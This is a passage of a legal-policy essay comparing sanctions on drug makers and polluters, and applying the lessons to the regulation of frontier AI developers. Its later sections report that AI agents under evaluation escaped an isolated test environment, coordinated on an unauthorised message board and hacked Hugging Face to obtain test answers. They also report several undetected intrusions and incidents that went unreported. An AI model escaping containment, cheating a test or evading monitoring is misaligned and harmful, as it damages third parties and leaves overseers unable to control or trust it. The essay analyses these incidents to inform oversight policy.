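| Four executives of Synthes, a maker of surgical implants | Prison | Excluded in 2012 |
| Scott Harkonen, InterMune | Probation with six months' home confinement, though prosecutors wanted ten years in prison | Five years |
| Gary Osborn, Apothécure, a pharmacy | Probation with 90 days' home detention, and a $100,000 fine | None |

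The harshest sentences went to people whose own conduct was bad. The Synthes executives had tested a bone cement on patients without permission and kept selling it until three people had died in surgery. The judge said he could find no earlier case under the doctrine with similar facts. Osborn, whose pharmacy's faulty medicine also killed three patients, admitted only that he was responsible for its procedures and equipment. Two prosecutions of people who allegedly knew of wrongdoing failed. A judge acquitted a GSK lawyer in 2011, and prosecutors dropped charges against managers at the device maker Stryker Biotech once doctors were ready to testify that nobody had misled them.

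An executive can also escape the inspector general's power over managers by leaving the company, because that power covers only people who still run or own part of the company when the inspector general acts. In the drug industry, the settlement often comes years after the conduct. If Germany copied this power, its law should base the sanction on the job someone held when the violation happened.

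Harsher consequences may also reduce the number of convictions. Executives used to accept guilty pleas because a plea meant a small fine and perhaps probation. Fleder (2012), in *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*, expected more of them to insist on a trial once a plea could end their careers. Prosecutors would then have the resources to pursue fewer people, so the penalty (F) would rise but the probability of conviction (p) would fall.

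There is little evidence on whether these cases changed how other firms behave. The inspector general promised to track whether excluding executives reduced reoffending, but even good figures would mostly cover firms it had already caught. The Purdue convictions didn't deter everyone. In 2012, five years after them, Insys Therapeutics began bribing doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray, another opioid, and in 2020 a court sentenced its founder, John Kapoor, to five and a half years in prison. Other executives may have become more careful, but their number is unknown because they would never have come to a prosecutor's attention.

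### The thalidomide trial

West Germany's worst drug disaster tested whether prosecuting managers is enough in a country that can't convict a company. Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 under the name Contergan, as a sleeping pill available without a prescription. The country had no general law on medicines, and manufacturers decided how to test their own drugs. The company began receiving reports of nerve damage in 1958, and their number grew in 1960 and 1961, but it did not mention the problem in the drug's instructions until 1961.

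Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide on 27 November 1961, after a doctor linked it to birth defects. About five million West Germans had taken it by then, according to *Contergan* (Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm, 2017). It had damaged the limbs and organs of up to 10,000 unborn children worldwide, about half of them in West Germany.

Prosecutors in Aachen started investigating within weeks, but needed six and a half years to bring the case to trial. They collected 70,000 pages of evidence and wrote a 972-page indictment, as Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* reported. Seven executives stood trial from 27 May 1968 on charges including negligent homicide and bodily injury, according to the photo agency picture alliance. The prosecutors had to prove that thalidomide had caused the damage and that these particular men were to blame. The trial became a dispute between expert witnesses.

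In April 1970 Grünenthal agreed to pay the families DM 100 million. On 18 December the court discontinued the trial without a verdict. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, says the grounds were the defendants' minor guilt and a lack of public interest. It also points out that the law firm of Josef Neuberger, the state justice minister, had taken part in the defence. As minister he was the prosecutors' superior. That was a serious conflict of interest, but it does not prove that he influenced the outcome.

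The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017), a paper by parliament's research service, quotes at length the order in which the judges criticised Grünenthal. They held that a drug maker must normally act on even a slight suspicion of harm, because it should bear the risk while scientists are still undecided. They found that Grünenthal had told doctors and patients about the suspected nerve damage too late and too vaguely. They did not blame it for its testing before the launch, since careful tests might not have revealed the danger. They also criticised the health authorities for hesitating.

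The court described a breach of duty that had injured people, but nobody was convicted. With corporate criminal liability, prosecutors would not have had to divide the blame among seven men. It would not have settled the scientific dispute, though, and the judges could have dropped a case against the company on the same grounds. The authorities could not easily have fined Grünenthal either, because the general rule on fining companies took effect only in October 1968. Still, the failure to convict anyone in Aachen was not inevitable. Two decades later the BGH upheld the convictions of the leather-spray directors, who had also waited for proof while reports of injuries came in.

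The settlement was small for the harm, at DM 40,000 for each of the roughly 2,500 affected children whom the Bundestag's researchers count in West Germany. Parliament put the money into a foundation in 1971, added a similar amount of taxpayers' money and cancelled the victims' claims against the company, its owners and its staff. Germany's highest courts accepted this in 1975 and 1976. Victims were assured of a payment without having to win a lawsuit, but Grünenthal knew it would not have to pay more.

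The thalidomide disaster's lasting effect was on the rules for selling medicines. West Germany's first drug law, passed in 1961, only required companies to register a new medicine. The 1976 law required them to get approval before selling it, a change that Germany's drug regulator, BfArM, attributes to the disaster in its *History*.

Approval requirements had already kept thalidomide off the market in other countries. The broadcaster DW notes that East Germany had not approved the drug and had almost no affected children. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey resisted heavy pressure to approve it. Because the two German states had such similar populations, the contrast between them is better evidence for licensing than the Aachen trial is for or against prosecuting managers. But nobody had foreseen the birth defects. Kelsey thought the company's safety data were inadequate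 and kept asking for more, and the birth defects came to light while she waited.

### Closing drug factories

Authorities can also stop a company that already has permission. If FDA inspectors find serious faults in a foreign factory, the agency can issue an import alert, which lets officials hold the factory's products at the border. With an American factory, the agency usually negotiates a consent decree, a court order under which the company stops production or repairs its plant under outside supervision. These measures are rare. In 2011 the FDA sent about 1,700 warning letters across all the products it regulates and obtained about 16 injunctions, which include consent decrees.

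In 2008 the FDA blocked more than 30 generic medicines from two factories owned by the Indian company Ranbaxy, and it later accused one of the factories of falsifying test data. The ban kept suspect medicines off the American market at once, whether or not it deterred anyone. But five years of sanctions did not make the company clean up its other factories. Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree in 2012, and in 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies as part of a $500 million settlement. The FDA then banned products from a third factory in September 2013 and from a fourth in January 2014.

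British regulators had more success with the vaccine maker Chiron. In October 2004 they suspended the licence of its Liverpool factory after bacteria contaminated batches of flu vaccine. They did not need to prove anyone guilty. Chiron repaired the factory and regained its licence within about five months. However, the United States had relied on the factory for almost half of that winter's vaccine and had to ration the remaining supply.

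In the European Union, a drug factory that fails an inspection can receive a statement of non-compliance, which may lead authorities to recall its products, refuse imports or suspend a licence. Regulators issue perhaps 10 to 30 of these statements in a normal year, compared with about 2,000 certificates confirming good practice. That could mean most factories are well run or that inspectors avoid the harshest finding. Good compliance is a more plausible explanation here than it was for the few environmental crimes on record in Germany, because drug factories need regular inspections to keep their certificates.

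Regulators will suspend approvals on a large scale when patients have alternatives. French inspectors found in 2014 that staff at GVK Biosciences, an Indian research company, had manipulated heart tests in studies of generic drugs. In 2015 the European Commission suspended approvals for about 700 versions of medicines that relied on the company's studies, although the drug makers had not falsified anything themselves. National authorities could postpone the suspension for medicines that patients could not do without.

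American law also has debarment, a ban on working for companies that make or seek approval for drugs. Congress introduced it in 1992 after generic drug makers bribed FDA officials to speed up their applications. The FDA must permanently debar anyone convicted of a felony connected with the approval of a drug. Its list contains well over a hundred individuals and hardly any companies. For companies, the mandatory ban covers only applications for generic drugs, so it is little threat to a firm that mainly sells its own patented medicines.

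Closures of polluting factories are harder to count, but courts seem reluctant to order them. Billiet and colleagues cite research by Blondiau and Rousseau in which Flemish judges considered the social cost of a sanction as well as the environmental damage, and closing a firm costs society far more than fining it.

### Firms too important to shut

Exclusion from federal health programmes should be a greater threat to an American drug company than any fine. The inspector general must exclude a company convicted of a felony relating to healthcare fraud, normally for at least five years. Authorities exclude thousands of people and small providers every year, but hardly ever a large manufacturer. Gitterman reports the view that such companies consider themselves "too big" to exclude, because patients depend on their products.

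In the 2009 settlement, a Pfizer subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty over Bextra and took on a criminal fine of about $1.2 billion. Pfizer itself was not convicted. CNN reported in 2010 that the subsidiary was a shell company, created in 2007, that had never sold a pill. The government could therefore exclude it without affecting patients. Officials told CNN that excluding Pfizer would have harmed patients and employees who had done nothing wrong.

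In the other large settlements, Eli Lilly, Abbott, GSK and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen avoided compulsory exclusion more simply, by pleading guilty to misdemeanours. The threat of exclusion may have had some effect without being used, by persuading these companies to settle and accept integrity agreements. But it also pushed prosecutors towards weaker convictions. Although the United States has broad corporate criminal liability, the conviction in Pfizer's case fell on a company with no customers to lose.

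American prosecutors often recall Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of their conviction. This suggests that prosecutors exaggerate the danger that a conviction will destroy a company. But they may have avoided convicting the companies most likely to fail, and drug makers that pleaded guilty to misdemeanours never faced the full consequences.

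Drug regulators make similar exceptions to factory bans. When the FDA blocked Ranbaxy's products in 2008, it let one antiviral medicine through because nobody else supplied it. In late 2022 its inspectors found employees destroying records at an Indian factory owned by Intas. The company made about half of the cisplatin, a basic cancer drug, used in the United States. Intas stopped production, and hospitals ran short. The FDA banned the factory's products in 2023 but exempted cisplatin and several other drugs. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had let more than 20 banned foreign factories keep sending at least 150 medicines or ingredients to the United States since 2013. A manufacturer that dominates the supply of an essential drug therefore has less to fear from bad inspections than its smaller rivals.

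Governments also protect employers from closure. In July 2012 an Italian judge ordered the most polluting parts of the ILVA steelworks in Taranto to close. The steelworks employed about 12,000 people, and experts had linked it to hundreds of deaths. That December the government passed a decree to keep it running for up to three years while it cleaned up, and Italy's constitutional court upheld the decree in 2013. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state had failed to protect people living nearby. The owners were convicted in 2021, but an appeal court annulled the verdict in 2024 and the case had to start again in another court.

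A smaller penalty can deter better than a ruinous one if the authority is more likely to impose it. Suppose a company would gain €300 million from a violation and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. Losing all its public customers would cost it €10 billion, but managers see only a 2 per cent chance that the authority would go that far if it caught them, so the expected penalty is €100 million. If the authority could instead impose a €1 billion sanction, and managers thought it would do so in 70 per cent of cases, the expected penalty would be €350 million, enough to outweigh the gain and deter them.

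Reformers have suggested several sanctions that leave the useful part of the business running, and regulators have tried some of them.

- **Removing the people.** KV Pharmaceutical avoided exclusion when Hermelin gave up his control of the company. This works best when one person is clearly responsible, and the others may carry on as before.
- **Selling the division.** Synthes had to sell Norian, the subsidiary that made the bone cement. The product survived under a new owner, while Synthes lost the business it had abused.
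- **Ending a monopoly.** In 2012 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that companies guilty of certain frauds should lose their exclusive right to sell the drug concerned. Patients would have kept the medicine and probably paid less. The Senate rejected the idea by a large majority.
- **Putting in a commissioner.** Under Italy's Decree 231, if closing a company would seriously harm the public or employment, a judge can let it continue under a court-appointed commissioner and confiscate the profit from that period.

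Appointing a commissioner to run the company comes closest to removing its incentive to become indispensable, because shareholders lose their profit while customers keep their supply. But few outsiders would be competent to take over a complicated laboratory at short notice.

The biotechnology company Genzyme received another kind of graduated sanction after a virus contaminated its factory near Boston in 2009. The factory made medicines for rare diseases, and those medicines had few or no substitutes. Under a consent decree in 2010, the FDA let Genzyme keep producing them under supervision. The company paid $175 million upfront and would have lost 18.5 per cent of its revenue from certain products if it missed deadlines for moving part of its production elsewhere. Each month of delay would have cost Genzyme money, so the FDA could enforce the deadlines without cutting off patients' medicines.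 Genzyme's drug for Fabry disease still ran short until 2012 because the company had no second factory ready to make it.

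## How far the evidence carries over to catastrophic AI practices

FDA inspectors could walk through Genzyme's factory, and American water authorities read a paper mill's discharge figures every month. No authority observes companies as closely when they train or test AI models. AI development also differs from pollution and drug making in how much harm is possible, where the companies are, how much they gain from a violation and how precise the rules are. Each difference favours some tools over others.

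### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computers, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how the agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. According to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that Slabe cites, about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

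Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but did not name a culprit. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. According to Cornelißen's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI nach Agenten-Hack* (2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs and noticed the loss of control only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI says its security team found unusual activity internally, but Smith notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* that it gave no date.

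Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions that it had not noticed. More incidents at OpenAI also came to light.

| Incident | How it came to light | Formal report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a registry of software packages, May | Outside researchers published it in September | No |
| Australian government health portal, June | OpenAI admitted it after the Hugging Face case | OpenAI has not said |
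| Hugging Face, July | The victim announced it | Yes |
| A German-language wiki that agents used as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it in September | Accounts conflict |

On the wiki, Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv writes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI never sent one. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they tried to exploit security flaws. In October, Wikipedia's operators found signs that OpenAI's agents had edited pages and caused heavy traffic, according to WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026).

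Nothing suggests that an AI regulator discovered any of these incidents. Outsiders noticed several of them because an agent that breaks into someone's computers leaves traces there, but a skipped weapons test leaves no traces outside the company. An inspector can sample a river without the mill's permission, but he can learn that a test was skipped only from the developer's records or staff. The evidence from the mills therefore carries over only if the law makes developers produce something like the mills' monthly reports.

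### Whether any law required a report

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term all three define identically. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion under any of these laws. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would often need to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it had to report it, even though the report is supposed to prompt an investigation.

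EU law came closer, because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems. It covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take property to mean physical objects, but the agents took data. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

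Another difficulty was that the Act's duties apply to models on the market, but the unreleased model did most of the damage. Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI's duty to report arose more naturally from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it owed the EU no report.

A rule this uncertain leaves developers to decide much of what they report. LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposes a better trigger in its advice on California's law. Developers would have to report the theft of unreleased model files, a model's escape from its developer's controls, and any cyberattack a model carries out on its own, whether or not harm follows. They would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that duty, a developer that monitored its agents less closely would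 have less to report.

Bastians and Herbosch would consider protecting developers from sanctions if they report incidents, as in aviation. That would probably lead to more reports, and an accidental escape is a good candidate for leniency. But a developer that deliberately skipped a test should not gain immunity by reporting the consequences.

### Making a laboratory visible

Incident reports contain only what a developer has noticed and chosen to tell, so somebody has to check for skipped tests. The mills' reports were fairly reliable because inspectors could take their own samples and falsifying a report could lead to prison. Auditors of an AI laboratory could ask for the raw records of a test, including the model's answers and the computer logs, which are much harder to invent than a summary. The Commission can also demand access to the model and repeat the test. By September the EU's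 cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Staff are the other source of information. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't pay them. If Europe copied the American rule that rewarded informers in the drug cases, a 15 per cent reward from a €600 million fine would be €90 million. Most of the witnesses work in California, so rewards might reach them more easily than European employment law does.

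Suppose auditors check a random third of test reports and always find a missing test when they check. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that an employee reports a skipped test to the AI Office. If the two are independent, a developer that skips the test escapes both with a probability of 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The maximum AI Act fine would offset the example developer's €300 million gain only if the chance of being caught were at least 50 per cent, which audits and whistleblowers reach together but not separately.

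Poor visibility weakens the tools that depend on proving what happened inside the company, especially criminal charges against it or its managers. It affects licensing less, because the applicant has to produce the evidence. Fines for a missing report or audit also remain effective, because the violation would be about as easy to prove as a mill's failure to file a monthly report.

### Penalties before the harm

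Researchers could measure deterrence among paper mills because the mills exceeded their pollution limits hundreds of times, and other mills nearby could learn from each fine. An AI catastrophe might happen only once and bankrupt the developer, so penalties must apply to dangerous conduct even when nobody has been hurt.

Such conduct may be frequent enough for regular enforcement. According to the Californian complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in tests more than 80 times. But fining developers for every escape would be a mistake, because the AI Act requires tests that provoke dangerous behaviour, and the fines would lead developers to run gentler ones. The offence should be running such a test without proper isolation and live monitoring, or concealing what happened. A developer that had taken those precautions would not be fined if an agent still escaped.

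German law would have provided little recourse if the agents had attacked a company in Munich. The hacking offences in the Penal Code require intent, and no human intended the attack, so Section 30 OWiG would not have applied to the developer.

Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than suing. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Fifteen American states demanded records and tighter controls, and Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws. In September the non-profit organisation LASST asked a San Francisco court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST sought no damages and relied partly on a California law that stops companies from arguing that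 an AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without enough supervision and misled the public about the safety of its tests.

These suits suggest that civil law can be useful whatever the size of the damage, because a court can forbid further intrusions. German courts can also issue such orders to protect someone whose rights are at risk of being violated again, but the fine for each breach is at most €250,000, less than a thousandth of the example developer's gain. Slabe's proposed offence might not have covered the intrusion, because the theft of some datasets and credentials could fall below its threshold of harm.

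### Developers in California

Punishing conduct before it causes harm is difficult for a country like Germany, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. German law can reach an act abroad if the harm that the offence requires occurs in Germany. If engineers in San Francisco skip a test and nobody is hurt, that condition is not met. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by making it an offence to sell an untested model in Europe, since the sale takes place there.

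A European authority would also have difficulty collecting the fine, because American courts do not normally enforce other countries' penalties. The authority can count only on assets in Europe, where a local sales subsidiary may own very little, so a developer would pay mainly to keep its European customers.

That gives a small state little power on its own. Suppose the example developer makes €5 billion of its €20 billion sales in the EU and €100 million in Austria. A €600 million fine from Austria would equal six years of Austrian sales, and the developer might simply leave. The same fine from the EU would be 12 per cent of one year's sales there, so leaving would make no sense. Germany, with perhaps €1 billion of sales, is in between.

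Fines and withdrawal orders at EU level are therefore better suited to developers based abroad. National corporate criminal liability is weaker against them, because a German conviction of a Californian company would bring publicity but few new ways to make it obey. Personal penalties are weaker too, since the people who decide about training are in America. German measures would still work against a developer in Germany, its managers and any data centre on German soil.

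Making market access conditional on compliance does not work against a developer that keeps its model to itself. The wiki incident shows that an American company's agents can interfere with European websites during internal work. Bastians and Herbosch would extend the duty to report to internal models with a foreseeable and substantial effect in the EU, though they doubt that the current Act goes that far. Even with that extension, the EU could enforce the duty only against developers that also want to sell something in Europe.

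### The value of being first

The example so far assumes a gain of €300 million, which may be far too low. Suppose investors value the developer at €400 billion and would pay 5 per cent more if it released the best model before its rivals. Being first would then be worth €20 billion to its shareholders. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3 per cent of that gain, so it would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be imposed. In this respect AI developers resemble drug companies more than paper mills.

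Suspending the model takes away the lead itself. If skipping the test brings the release forward by three months, an immediate six-month suspension leaves the developer behind where it would have been if it had run the test. Unlike with disgorgement, the authority doesn't have to estimate what the lead was worth.

Developers might welcome rules that hold back their rivals. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. These statements don't commit them to anything, but each of them would find it easier to slow down if the others had to.

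A government may still hesitate to withdraw a model that its businesses use every day, as American regulators hesitated over drug makers they could not replace. It may also face political pressure. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Dependence on American models also exposes Europe to American decisions. According to Cornelißen, US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June showed how quickly a model can become unavailable.

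AI models are easier to replace than some medicines, though. Customers can move to a competitor or go back to the developer's previous model, so an order can cover the newest model and leave the rest on sale. No hospital or bank relies on a model on the day it is released, but thousands may a year later, so an authority will find it much easier to refuse permission at the start than to order a recall afterwards. This is a good argument for licences over the AI Act's present system.

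### Rules without numbers

A mill's permit limits its discharge of solids to a set number of kilograms, but the AI Act's duties are open-ended standards. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the RubyGems one, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report serious incidents narrowly. The Commission might not be able to prove that this reading was negligent.

Vague duties are a particular problem for punishment because the German constitution requires statutes to define punishable conduct in advance, whether the penalty is criminal or an administrative fine. Negligence law can use an open standard because someone has already been hurt. Once customers were in intensive care, the leather-spray directors could hardly claim they did not know what was expected of them. A law that punishes unsafe conduct before anyone is hurt has to describe that conduct more exactly.

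Numerical thresholds would not solve this. California's reporting law covers models that needed more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was above that line. It is more promising to punish people for missing a defined step, such as running a listed test, keeping its records for five years or reporting an escape within days. The authority can then set more demanding duties for each company in licence conditions or the binding commitments that the AI Act allows, so that a manager who breaks a written condition cannot claim it was unclear.

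The vagueness of the general rules therefore strengthens the case for licences, while criminal law and personal penalties should be kept for missed steps, broken conditions and lies. Civil courts can apply open standards because they judge conduct after the fact and don't have to punish anyone.

### The AI Office since August 2026

Although the European Commission prefers informal dialogue, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office, and covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

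On 11 September, after the news about RubyGems, a Commission spokesman told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

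By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers intrusions that happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it lost that argument in court, developers would know that much of their internal testing was beyond the Commission's reach.

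Christoph notes that the first year of enforcing the Digital Services Act passed without a fine, so four months without one is not slow. But Norwegian importers ignored a regulator that they expected to warn them first, and AI developers may do the same if their regulator spends a long time exchanging letters with them.

The AI Office's capacity is a more serious worry. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Uuk describes an open letter in November that urged the EU to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' statements about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the audits in the earlier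 calculation would not happen, and catching a skipped test would depend on whistleblowers.

### The example developer again

The developer with €20 billion in turnover still gains €300 million if it skips the weapons test. The table shows what each tool adds and what would have to make up for its weakness.

| Tool | Effect on the developer | Main gap | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine | Up to €600 million | Rarely certain, and small beside the value of being first | Audits and suspension of the model |
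| Licence | No legal sale without proof of the test | Dangers that no test covers | Incident reports and liability to victims |
| Named executive | The head of release risks a fine, a ban or prison | Hard to enforce in California | A responsible manager in the EU, and sanctions on the company |
| Strict liability with insurance | Compensation, and an insurer that inspects | Expected loss far below the gain | Penalties before any harm |
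| Corporate criminal liability | A public trial and a duty to investigate | Needs an offence, and adds little abroad | A duty to test, enforced at EU level |

A rough calculation shows how the tools work together. Suppose the Commission fines the developer €300 million, half the maximum, and suspends only the new model for six months, and that the developer loses only €500 million in sales because most customers return to the old model. Suspending only the new model does customers little harm, so assume managers expect a suspension in 70 per cent of the cases in which the Commission catches them. The suspension then adds €350 million to the average cost of being caught.

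| Enforcement | Chance of being caught | Average cost if caught | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, with few checks | 10% | €300 million | €30 million |
| Fine, with audits and whistleblowers | 50% | €300 million | €150 million |
| Fine and suspension, with few checks | 10% | €650 million | €65 million |
| Fine and suspension, with audits and whistleblowers | 50% | €650 million | €325 million |

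Only the last combination outweighs the gain, and it does so narrowly and without the maximum fine. If being first were worth €1 billion, the developer would go ahead unless the suspension came early enough to destroy its lead. A licence is more reliable here because the developer would have to forge the test results to get one.

Better detection also makes personal penalties realistic. If the head of release has a one in ten chance of being caught, deterring her would take a fine of more than €17 million, on top of the bonus and pay she would lose. If the chance is one in two, just over €1 million is enough. If she works in San Francisco, a European court probably can't make her pay the fine, so the licence application should also require the signature of an EU-based manager with access to the test records.

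Developers should remain liable to victims as a backstop to these measures, mainly for dangers that the licence conditions do not mention. Convicting the company itself is the least necessary part if an EU authority can already fine the developer and suspend its model. It would add most against a developer based in Germany, where prosecutors would be obliged to investigate.

The combination is much weaker if the developer uses the model only on its own computers in California. A developer with no European customers would have nothing to lose.
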